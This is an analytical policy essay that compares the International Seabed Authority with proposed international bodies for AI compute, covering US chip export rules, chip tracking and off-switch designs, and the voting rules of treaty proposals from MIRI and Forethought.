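American licensing is the clearest test of how much power the Authority has without custody and without a major state as a member. A US law of 1980, which Congress intended as a stopgap, lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license Americans to mine the international seabed, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up its use. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) explains that since January 2026 companies have been able to apply for exploration and mining rights together. The Metals Company's American subsidiary did so the day after the change, for 65,000 square kilometres that partly overlap the NORI and TOML contracts. Alberts and Alegría found that the area of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone where companies hold or have requested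 American rights is about half the size of the area the Authority has under contract there, and includes some of the Authority's reserved areas. NOAA treats seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, and the Authority has no ships to stop it and no vote or contribution to withhold from a non-member. But under Article 137, the Authority's members may not recognise rights to minerals taken outside the convention. A miner with an American permit might therefore have trouble selling or processing nodules in most other countries, if those governments were willing to turn away the metal as coffee importers had to turn away unstamped bags. As of November 2026 this remained untested. Boursorama's *Metals Company prévoit une décision de certification pour la demande consolidée* reports that The Metals Company expected NOAA to decide by mid-December whether to certify its application, a step that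 comes before any permit, and conservation groups were already suing over the certification of an earlier application.

The Authority's members have been more united on its exclusive mandate than on the mining code. According to IISD's *Complexity and Controversy Dominate Talks on Deep Seabed Exploitation Rules*, they unanimously supported the mandate in July 2026 and discussed asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber for an advisory opinion on mining outside the convention. Such an opinion would not bind the United States, but it might make banks, insurers and metal buyers more cautious.

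The Authority does have direct power over its own contractors. After The Metals Company turned to the US government, the Legal and Technical Commission began investigating whether contractors were breaking their obligations, and singled out NORI and TOML. Both had applied to extend their fifteen-year exploration contracts. They sued, complaining that the Commission had given them no notice and had never disclosed its reasons.

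On 18 July 2026 the Chamber ordered the Authority to give the companies the information they had requested and to treat them fairly while the inquiry continued. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) reports that the judges were unanimous. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes the proceedings as the first in which judges have examined the limits on the Authority's discretion. The orders were interim, so the Chamber had not decided whether the companies broke their contracts or whether the Authority could punish a contractor for what its parent company did in another country.

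The Authority extended NORI's contract before the end of the month, according to PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026), which uses Nauru's name for itself. The orders may have influenced the decision, but the Authority had limited room to refuse. Under the 1994 agreement, it must grant an extension of up to five years at a time to a contractor that has tried in good faith to meet its obligations but has been delayed by circumstances outside its control or by a market that doesn't yet justify mining.

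The lawsuits also show that the Authority's contracts still have value. The Metals Company's subsidiaries went to court to protect their rights under the convention while a sister company was asking the United States for some of the same seabed. They may just have wanted a fallback in case the United States changed its policy. But a contract from the Authority also offers a title to the nodules that 172 members have agreed to recognise, which NOAA can't offer.

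## 2023 to 2026: who would hold each power over AI compute

Unlike a seabed nodule, which has no owner until someone lifts it, every frontier chip already has an owner and a host state, and often a foreign government that can stop its sale. An international body for compute could therefore gain power only at the expense of a company or state that has it now. Researchers have proposed several such bodies since 2023. Meanwhile, the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips, has been extending its control over chips in other countries.

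### Who holds the chips now

Companies own most frontier compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) puts their share of the computing power in its dataset at 80 per cent, up from 40 per cent in 2019. About 75 per cent of the computing power in the dataset was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. These figures are rough because the dataset covered at most a fifth of the world's AI supercomputing power, companies have built a great deal since early 2025, and Chinese owners have good reason not to disclose their clusters.

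The owner usually decides who uses the chips. Large cloud companies such as Microsoft and Google rent capacity to AI developers and also build their own models, so they must choose between their own projects and those of paying rivals. Private miners feared the same conflict of interest from the Enterprise, the Seabed Authority's planned mining company.

The host state can override the owner by requisitioning a data centre or cutting off its electricity. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the American president can take the less drastic step of putting defence orders ahead of a company's other work. The company would keep its chips and its building but lose the right to decide which customer comes first.

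Suppose a Singaporean company owns 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, keeps them in a Malaysian data centre and rents them all to a Chinese AI developer. Title is in Singapore, custody is in Malaysia, and the Chinese developer decides what to train. American controls on shipping chips to China would not have covered the rental, because none of the chips is in China.

### An American veto over foreign data centres

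The US Commerce Department closed much of this gap on 16 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The limit also applies to companies from Macau and about twenty other countries, including Russia and Iran.

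Twelve million units is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The 1,000 chips in Malaysia come to about 16 million, so renting them out would need a licence, while a rental of 700 would not. The rule counts linked data centres together, so splitting the chips between two buildings that shared the work wouldn't remove the need for a licence. It also covers chips already in place if their owner later rents them to a restricted company. Washington can therefore object to a new use of chips years after their sale, even though it doesn't own or hold them.

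It can't switch them off, however. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that data centres already serving restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence or face limits on future exports. That threat is serious for an operator that expects to keep buying American chips, but less so for one that can replace them with Chinese ones. The American veto depends on the United States remaining nearly the only supplier, which no treaty guarantees.

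The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company that meets reporting requirements. Officials will judge each application partly on how well the destination enforces its own export controls, which gives those governments a reason to tighten their laws. Shortly before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

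The Commerce Department formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had never enforced. The rule would have given most countries an allowance equal to about 50,000 H100s over three years, an allocation system much like the coffee quotas. Under case-by-case licensing, the United States can refuse a particular buyer without deciding how much compute each country should have.

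The AI Overwatch Act, as introduced, would give Congress a share of this veto. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain sales to China, and Congress could block a sale by enacting a joint resolution in that time. If Congress did nothing, the sale could go ahead. The president can normally veto a joint resolution, so blocking a sale he wanted could take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

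Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. They also attached the Match Act, which covers chip-making equipment, and the Chip Security Act, which concerns tracking. None of the three was law yet, although Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

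Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November, under pressure that came partly from a scandal over a customer under investigation for smuggling chips to China. He returned 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied the company's board directly, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The head of the government that licenses Nvidia's exports thus intervened in the choice of who runs the company.

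### Finding a chip and switching it off

The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have some way to show whether anyone has diverted them. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) lists three: inspections, sworn statements by companies, and a signal from the processor when it connects. The Commerce Department would choose among them. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, rightly notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the House committee's text calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require surprise visits, so owners who know when inspectors are coming can prepare.

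A signal is harder to fake. In the usual design, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key built into it, and the server times the exchange. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so if the exchange takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem nearer unless somebody has stolen its key. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is near Singapore, but it can't prove that one is in Shenzhen. A chip that stops replying may have been smuggled, or it may be broken.

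Companies have given mixed accounts of whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman cosponsoring the bill, claims that Nvidia's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

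Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to run its existing tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool covers more than 100,000 processors, a small fraction of the millions Nvidia has sold, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The company will also check customers' sites after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not announced any penalties for customers who fail to comply.

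Off-switches are much less advanced. The Chip Security Act would help the government find a smuggled chip but not disable it. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced processors to check for a valid licence before connecting. Nvidia has opposed such features. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers could exploit them.

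An off-switch also needs a default rule. Under one rule, the chip runs until it receives an order to stop, so a host state can try to keep it running by disconnecting the data centre from outside networks. Under the other, the chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission to run, so disconnecting it would only hasten the shutdown. But somebody has to keep renewing that permission, and if nine governments must all sign a monthly renewal, any one of them can shut the data centre down by doing nothing. Under either rule, the switch would also have to withstand tampering by engineers who might have physical access to the chip for years.

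### Three international bodies and a licensing system

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California that campaigns against building superintelligence, has published a draft treaty to halt its development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on AI training under a council that would begin with the United States and China. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, instead describes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Forethought calls this project "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite organisation that the United States and its partners founded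 in 1964.

Another proposal from 2026 would pool most frontier compute under one international organisation and let a minority of member states shut it down. Licensing designs are less ambitious. They leave the chips where they are and have an international body judge how well each state regulates them.

| | Scher and colleagues | Forethought | Pooled compute | Licensing designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
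| Title to chips | No transfer in the outline | Unspecified; the body owns the models | Unspecified | Present owners |
| Custody | Monitored sites in host states | Data centres in founding states, half in the United States | A few sites under the body's supervision | Present operators |
| Allocation authority | Authorities approve medium-sized training runs | The body, for its own project and very large outside runs | The body, later through national quotas | Present owners, under national rules |
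| The body's own use | None described | Building AGI | Safe AI and defences | At most, testing models |
| Power to stop use | Ban on large training runs | Off-switches for founding members | Off-switches for about 30 per cent of members | Loss of access to chips or markets |
| If there is no decision | Limits stay as they are | Mostly unspecified | Unspecified | Depends on how certificates expire |

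### The council of two

The MIRI plan would limit the total number of arithmetic operations used in a training run. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. At half its rated speed, a cluster of 750 H100s, the size at which the American licence rule begins to apply, would reach the lower limit in under eight hours and the upper one in about a month. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the plan would allow.

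Intelligence and law enforcement agencies would look for existing chips through supply records, power use and whistleblowers. States would consolidate the chips in monitored facilities, where inspectors would check whether they were running existing models or training new ones. Companies could still own their chips and choose their customers, but they could no longer train whatever they liked. This limit on allocation authority would be much narrower than the one in the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, under which states would have leased their fuel from an international owner.

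The plan's outline doesn't give a voting rule for the council. The council has two members, so any rule that requires more than half the votes gives each a veto. If they can't agree to change the limits, the old ones presumably stay in force.

That default would become looser over time. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms and data to make models trained at the same limit more capable each year. A government that wanted more powerful AI could therefore block every proposal to lower the limit and wait. The Tin Council's floor price similarly rose without a vote when exchange rates moved. But deadlock would block medium-sized training runs, which couldn't start without approval.

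Other powerful states could join the council later, but Scher and colleagues keep the number small so that it can act quickly. States outside the council would still have to obey its limits. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to persuade nearly all of these states to join the agreement, with sanctions where persuasion fails. American and Chinese agencies could also verify each other's compliance independently instead of relying only on a joint inspectorate. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the plan creates some risk of authoritarian rule, that it gives up the American lead, and that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

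### Fifty-two per cent for Washington

Forethought's project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would be allocated by equity, of which the United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders a combined 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that complied with the project's limits on training, whether or not they joined, and companies and other countries could buy the remaining 23 per cent.

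A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. But the draft treaty in the appendix leaves out the requirement for the founders' agreement. It also gives companies no votes, so if companies bought all of the 23 per cent, the United States would hold more than two thirds of the remaining votes.

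The treaty gives the body title to the models and other intellectual property but doesn't specify who would own the chips. Because the body would hire companies to develop the AI, the chips could belong to an American contractor and be housed in an American data centre, with the United States also casting most of the votes. If the body bought the chips itself, it would need a lot of money. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade and proposes that the body raise money by selling equity in stages. It doesn't say whether the body could also borrow against its chips, as the Tin Council did against its tin.

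Off-switches are supposed to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once AGI exists. The leaders of all nine founding members would have access to the switches, which could mean that any one leader can use them or that all nine must agree. The United States could protect its own takeover by refusing if agreement had to be unanimous, and New Zealand could halt a trillion-dollar project by itself if one leader were enough. A rule between these extremes, such as requiring any three founders to agree, would be more workable, but the proposal doesn't give one.

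The founders would also share control of the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and at least six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. The United States could not unlock them alone or stop six other founders from doing so. Forethought adds the condition "if technically feasible", which is warranted because this arrangement would protect a stored model better than one in daily use. A computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, so a usable copy would then exist in the memory of chips on some state's territory.

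The draft treaty includes neither the off-switches nor the split weights. Negotiators who started from that text would give Washington its majority without these safeguards, and the other founders would have to bargain to restore them. Forethought presents the whole proposal as a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

The body would be the main user of its own compute, since its purpose is to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. The treaty would forbid it from making an AI loyal to one country or person, and deploying a model would be a major decision. But the list of major decisions doesn't include how staff use a model inside the project before deployment. At that stage, the model might already be doing much of the research on its successor, and a simple majority could apparently decide how to use it.

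Member states would need the body's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the MIRI limit. Such a run would take about 230,000 H100s working at half speed for 100 days, so members could do a good deal of AI development without approval. They would also keep the right to buy advanced chips.

The treaty is an interim arrangement. Members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner, but the treaty has no provision for which rules apply if they miss the deadline. Euratom's supposedly temporary supply rules are still in force after more than sixty years, so the United States could have reason to let talks on a permanent arrangement fail.

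### A shutdown by 30 per cent of members

The plan to pool compute is modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s. An executive would run the organisation with considerable independence, but a parliament could dismiss the executive. The organisation would begin with the largest existing training centres and gradually move frontier compute to a few supervised sites. Research using more than a set amount of compute could take place only at those sites, and the organisation would lower the threshold as algorithms improved.

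It could punish a state by cutting off its access to the most advanced models, then to all advanced models, and finally to ordinary compute. Harsher penalties would need broader support, but the plan gives no figures. Once the situation had stabilised, states would regain some control through quotas that took account of population and need.

Member states would also have off-switches that worked without the organisation's consent. The plan suggests, as an illustration, that about 30 per cent of members acting together could use them. In a body with 40 equal members, 12 could shut down a site even if the other 28 objected. The low threshold is meant to keep a large coalition from protecting a dangerous project, while still preventing one or two states from stopping everything.

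The plan doesn't specify how the chips would come back on. If a restart needs a majority, the same 12 members could switch the site off again the next day. If a restart needs more than 70 per cent, they could keep the site off permanently. The plan also doesn't specify whether states would have equal votes. If votes were weighted by compute, the United States could probably reach 30 per cent by itself.

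As a final safeguard, the sites would be far from cities so that a state could bomb one without killing many civilians if the organisation or its host went rogue. Only countries with suitable weapons could use this safeguard, and each site would need a host state willing to accept it as a target. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed spreading dangerous plants among countries to deter seizures, but a plan that keeps compute in very few places could spread its sites much less.

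The organisation itself would use advanced AI only to develop safe systems, strengthen defences and carry out other temporary tasks under members' supervision. Defences could include military technology that favours the defender, a category that governments often disagree about. The plan leaves open whether the organisation would buy, lease or confiscate the companies' data centres. Leasing would be cheaper at first, but the companies would keep title and could ask for their chips back when the lease ended.

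### Leaving the chips with states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify states rather than companies. A certified state would have domestic rules that met common standards and would enforce them on its own developers. Other members could refuse imports that relied on AI from an uncertified state and stop selling chips to that state. The United Nations' civil aviation agency similarly audits how governments supervise their airlines.

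Haydn Belfield's 2025 proposal combines national regulation with an international agency that would test models and accredit national regulators. A separate agreement would give states access to the best chips only if they accepted oversight of large-scale training. Belfield would also go beyond licensing by having the United States lead a project of allied governments and companies for the largest training runs.

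In the licensing parts of both proposals, companies keep title to the chips and, within national rules, still decide who uses them. The international body has a veto over states' access to chips or markets, but relies on national customs and export officials to enforce it, as the coffee organisation did. The body itself needs relatively little compute, because testing a model takes far less than training one.

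The default rule would matter more. It would decide whether a state's certificate lapses or stays valid if its term ends while members are still arguing about the state's safety record. If it lapses, a blocking minority can cut the state off from new chips without proving that it broke a rule. If it stays valid, a careless state with a few allies can keep buying. Chip-exporting governments would have the most influence either way, because a certificate is of little use to a country if the US government still refuses the export licence.

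### The American and Chinese talks

The two governments that MIRI would put in charge have begun official talks, though on a much narrower subject. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that they would hold the dialogue by November. According to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, set out an agenda before the Shenzhen summit under which the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and alert each other directly to serious incidents.

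AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed at the summit on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives Bessent's account that they also agreed AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Such an agreement restricts what each army does with its chips but gives neither government any power over the other's compute. The announced agenda doesn't include joint ownership, allocation or off-switches.

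An incident channel could still help a later agreement, since officials would learn whom to call and what the other side considers serious. But the United States tightened its export controls three days before the leaders met, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* points out that China's account of the meeting did not mention chips. In an interview that week, Trump suggested that the United States might let Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

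## Which combination would concentrate most power over compute

One way to rank these arrangements is by what the people who control the body could do immediately without anyone else's consent, and by who could stop them. The test has to cover acts that the treaty forbids, since the worst abuses would probably violate it.

Suppose three host states together have a million H100s: 400,000 in state A, 350,000 in state B and 250,000 in state C. Companies run the chips and rent them to AI developers. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s in 2025 at about $500,000, so a million would have cost about $31 billion. At half their rated speed, the chips could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in a little over 23 days. Members of Forethought's project would need permission for any larger run.

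The table runs from the least power to the most.

| The body's powers | What its controllers could do tomorrow | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Title alone | Sell the chips or borrow against them | Courts and governments in the host states |
| Off-switch alone | Shut down any user, or all of them | Nobody at first; later, hosts that remove the switch or replace the chips |
| Custody alone | Lock users out, or break the treaty and use the chips themselves | The host state at each site |
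| Allocation alone | Award most of the chips to themselves or an ally | The companies running the chips, or their governments, by refusing |
| Custody and allocation | Start their own training run on all the chips | Host states, if enough of them act |
| Custody, allocation and exclusivity, with no outside veto | The same, while nobody else has the chips to compete | Host states, by force, if they act in time |

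The top and bottom of this ranking are fairly certain, but the order in between depends on whether companies obey the body and whether its staff obey the treaty. Allocation alone gives the body almost no power if companies ignore its decisions. Custody alone gives it much more power if its staff are willing to break the treaty than if they aren't.

### What title is worth

Title does bring income, which could free a body from relying on its members' contributions. A million chips rented at $2 an hour each would earn about $17.5 billion a year before electricity and other costs, enough to buy another 560,000 chips. The body could also borrow against the chips, as the Tin Council borrowed against its tin.

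A body that owns chips earns rent only if someone else pays to use them. If the treaty gave users the same free and unlimited right of use that Euratom's members have over their fuel, the body would own $31 billion of hardware and earn nothing from it. It also couldn't wait for a better offer, because unused chip time can't be recovered and newer chips make old ones less valuable. Title therefore adds most power to a body that already has custody or allocation authority, since that body can use the income to expand.

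The MIRI plan is some evidence that strict control doesn't require title, since inspectors would monitor every cluster larger than 16 H100s but companies would still own the chips.

### A resource the body can use itself

The coffee organisation could award a country a larger quota, but it had no use for coffee itself. A compute body could award itself 600,000 chips and train a model with them. Since that model might help design the next model, the body could gain more from favouring itself than from favouring any member.

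It could also keep the trained models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts chips, which a supplier can withhold, with trained models, which people can easily copy and share. The paper compares a chip to a centrifuge rather than to uranium, because the chip is where the processing happens. On that comparison, the warehouse at Ulba is a poor analogy for an international data centre, because it holds a fixed amount of fuel, whereas a data centre can keep producing models.

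A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Running it takes far less computing power than training it did. If a host state took back its chips on the twenty-fourth day, the body could already have a copy of the model elsewhere. A few weeks of misallocated compute could therefore have permanent effects, whereas misallocated reactor fuel does damage only until it runs out.

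### The power to stop

An off-switch gives its holder power even though it can't be used to train a model. A body that can shut down one site at a time can allocate compute by choosing which sites keep running. Shutting down the sites in states A and B would raise state C's share of the working chips from a quarter to 100%, and C might offer the body a lot in return.

The switch would be worth most to a holder with chips of its own. If state A could disable the chips in B and C, its own 400,000 would be the only ones still running. The American veto over foreign data centres is likewise worth more to the United States, which hosts so much of the world's compute, than it would be to a body with no chips. An international body that holds only an off-switch can demand concessions, but it would still depend on others to build anything.

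For now this is mostly hypothetical. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms able to withstand covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. They think engineers could then retrofit existing chips in a year or two if governments had already located them. Sastry and colleagues warn that kill switches create security risks, so someone other than the person named in the treaty may end up using one.

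### When host states can override the body

A host state's physical control over a site is a strong objection to ranking custody highly among the four powers. Kazakhstan's guards could keep the IAEA out of the fuel bank the agency owns there, and a host state could just as easily seize a data centre or cut off its electricity.

The objection is weaker when the body has sites in several states and also decides what runs on them. In the example, if state C cut the power, the other 750,000 chips could still finish the run in 31 days. If state A cut the power, the run would take 39 days. Even with only C's chips, it would take about 94 days. These figures optimistically assume that work can move between sites without losing speed, but they show that no single host could be sure of stopping the run.

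Spreading data centres among states, as the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed for nuclear plants, would protect the international body from any single host. This would help if a host went rogue, but it would also make the body harder to stop if the body itself did. Host states could still stop it by acting together, but each would have to notice the problem, agree that it was serious and accept losing its own compute.

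### Adding exclusivity

A government that distrusts the body can build its own cluster and at least keep up, unless the body has exclusivity. In that case, the government has to ask the body for the chips it would need to compete. If outsiders also have no veto, the only remaining check is force, and by then the body might have the best AI for predicting and resisting an attack.

A body could reach much the same position without a formal ban on buying chips. *Taking control* (2023) proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would do its own research and maintain an emergency kill switch. It also proposed a global cap on the compute used to train any AI system. If the cap exempted the consortium, only the consortium could train the largest models.

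By contrast, the agency in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would have almost no power to abuse. It would receive reports on how much computation each custodian had done, and it would set limits only through discussion with the signatory states. Its controllers could leak or misuse those reports, but they couldn't train a model or take anybody's chips. The agency could be paralyzed, though, because a state that disliked a proposed limit could prolong the discussion.

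### Thirty days in the MIRI plan

The outline has no voting rule, but the draft agreement in the MIRI plan's appendix requires the Executive Council to act by consensus, and without consensus nothing changes. The United States and China can each also veto decisions by the technical body that runs the agreement day to day.

The Director-General, who heads that body, can act alone only when waiting would create a security risk. The Director-General can then immediately change the limits on training for 30 days, after which the change needs the Council's approval. The clause is obviously meant for tightening a limit when somebody discovers a more efficient training method, but it doesn't rule out loosening one. If a limit were loosened, a million H100s could finish a run of 10²⁷ operations a week before the change had to be approved or reversed.

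Another rule makes this abuse much harder by requiring both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site to approve any monitored run in writing before it starts. A Director-General would therefore need help from both governments. The inspectors have to be there beforehand, because a million chips would pass the plan's ordinary limit of 10²⁴ operations in 34 minutes.

Washington and Beijing acting together face almost no check. The Director-General can authorise exceptions for activities that seem safe, including runs above the limit, and only a Council member can veto them. If the two governments agreed to exempt a project of their own, no other party could veto it. That seems unlikely while they are rivals, but Scher and colleagues think the agreement might have to last for decades.

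### How 52 votes could become two thirds

The United States would have 52 of the 100 votes in Forethought's project, so it could pass ordinary decisions alone and block any decision. For a major decision it would need another 15 votes, exactly the number the other eight founders have in total. If no country outside the founders supported the decision, any one of those eight could block it.

The American share of votes rises if companies buy some of the 23 per cent of equity open to newcomers, because companies' shares carry no votes. It also depends on how much of the 10 per cent reserved for countries in good standing carries votes. Some or all of it might not, because Forethought gives board seats only to countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment, and countries would receive the reserved equity without investing. The table assumes that every eligible vote is cast and that countries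 buy whatever companies don't.

| | Companies buy none of the 23 | Companies buy all 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved 10 carry votes | 52 of 100 (52.0%) | 52 of 77 (67.5%) |
| Reserved 10 carry no votes | 52 of 90 (57.8%) | 52 of 67 (77.6%) |

If the reserved equity carries votes, companies have to buy at least 22 of the 23 points before the United States has two thirds of the votes. If it doesn't, 12 points are enough. The United States could also have two thirds sooner, because the body would sell the open equity in stages. If unsold shares carry no votes, the United States would start with 52 of 77 votes and drop below two thirds only when other countries had bought more than one point.

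A government that began with two thirds of the votes might be able to prevent those purchases. Under the treaty text, the major decisions include whether to exclude a country that wants to join, whether a non-member is in good standing, and how to amend the treaty. The government could therefore keep out new voting members, sell the remaining shares to companies and rewrite the rules.

The main proposal guards against this by also requiring six of the nine founders to agree, so any four can block a major decision. By Coleman's method, an American proposal would pass with only 93 of the 256 possible combinations of support among the other eight founders. The treaty text omits the founders' rule, so once the United States had two thirds of the votes, its proposal would pass with any of the 256 combinations, including the one in which no other founder supported it.

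Ordinary decisions may matter just as much. The body can change the 10²⁷ threshold or permit someone to exceed it, and neither is on the list of major decisions. Washington could apparently use a simple majority to lower the threshold and then refuse the applications that followed, which would give the project near-exclusivity. The other founders could still threaten to withhold chips or manufacturing equipment, but this would be trade pressure outside the body's constitution.

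Forethought argues that the United States would probably dominate AI even without the project, and that modest constraints would still be an improvement. This is a reasonable defence of the main proposal, but it is much less convincing for the treaty text, under which the other founders would help pay for a project whose rules the United States might be able to change alone.

### Twelve members out of forty

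The plan to pool compute comes closest to the last row of the first table, because the body would have custody, allocation authority and exclusivity over frontier research. It falls short of that row because the members would have an off-switch, which any 12 could use in the earlier example of a body with 40 equal members.

A shutdown rule can fail by stopping safe work or by letting dangerous work continue. Suppose each member has a 10 per cent chance of wanting a shutdown in a false alarm and a 50 per cent chance in a real emergency. If members decide independently, the chances of a shutdown are as follows.

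| Members needed | False alarm | Real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5% | Almost certain |
| 12 | 0.04% | 99.7% |
| 21 | Almost none | 44% |

On these assumptions, 12 is a very good threshold. A single-member veto would stop nearly everything, and a majority rule would miss more than half of the real emergencies.

Members wouldn't decide independently, though. An alliance of 12 governments could shut down the body over a tariff dispute, and if none of them hosted or used many of the chips, other members would bear nearly all the cost. At $2 per chip per hour, leaving a million chips idle would waste $48 million a day. If votes were weighted by compute, the alliance would bear more of the cost of carrying out its threat, but in the example, A or B could then shut everything down alone.

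The rule also gives individual members bargaining power. If 11 members already want a shutdown, the body has to keep all 29 others from joining them, and each of the 29 can ask for a larger quota in return. But if a shutdown lasts only while 12 members support it, the body can end one that has exactly 12 supporters by winning back any one of them. Such a shutdown might therefore not last long, even if the danger was real.

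States outside the body create a harder problem. If state C never joined, a shutdown would stop 750,000 chips and leave only C's 250,000 running, so members would hesitate to use the off-switch even with good reason. The switch is therefore most usable when the body has exclusivity, which is also when its members most need protection from it.

It also has to work quickly. If members discovered an illegal training run after 23 days, switching off every chip could be too late to stop the body from copying the model.

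### Whether centralised control is worth the risk

Sastry and colleagues broadly favour governing AI through compute, but they also set out the main arguments against centralising control of it. Companies might capture a central authority and use it against their competitors. Governments that concentrated power in the past have entrenched inequality, suppressed dissent and made bad economic decisions. The world could also lose the ideas of developers whom that authority turned down. In early 2024 Sastry and colleagues judged that control over compute was still fairly widely distributed, so critics of centralisation could argue for keeping it that way.

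Defenders of central control reply that the status quo won't last. Scher and colleagues expect that, on the present course, a private company will probably build superintelligence, perhaps with government help, and that one to ten people might control it. They accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but think that danger is smaller. Supporters of pooling add that states competing to automate their economies and armies would need their citizens less and might stop listening to them.

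Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that a company is less likely than a national project or an international consortium to become a de facto world government, because the company's home government has far more hard power and can monitor it. A version of the essay on LessWrong, *thoughts on agi and world government*, adds that this government could take control of the company by force. That would restrain the company but give its power to one state, perhaps with even fewer outsiders able to object.

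A consortium of powerful states has no government above it, so its members have to restrain one another. Forethought's main argument for an international project over an American one is that each founder would have its own reasons to fear domination and would demand checks. But this argument depends on members having effective votes or working switches. Under the treaty text, the other founders would have neither if the United States held two thirds of the votes.

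The warning about one to ten people supports the MIRI plan better than it supports Forethought's. If a ban works, there is no superintelligence for anyone to capture. A body that builds superintelligence still has to decide who commands it, and the group making that decision may not be much larger than ten. A joint project has the stronger case if a ban would fail, because a secret project might then build superintelligence first, with no outside supervision.

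The critics seem right about a body with custody, allocation authority, exclusivity and no outside veto. It would remove the rivals and regulators that now limit AI companies, and it could keep what it built even if its members later dissolved it. The defenders have a better case for a body that can limit everyone's training runs but does none of its own, if its limits also bind the states that run it.

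Internal safeguards might narrow the gap. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends special internal audits, a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks, and response plans for several crises, including an internal power grab. Sastry and colleagues suggest inspectors general, judicial review and public reports. Most of these safeguards are slow, and the auditors would work for the organisation they were investigating. The auditors would protect members better if they had to report any unapproved training run to every government within a day or two, while there was still time to stop it.
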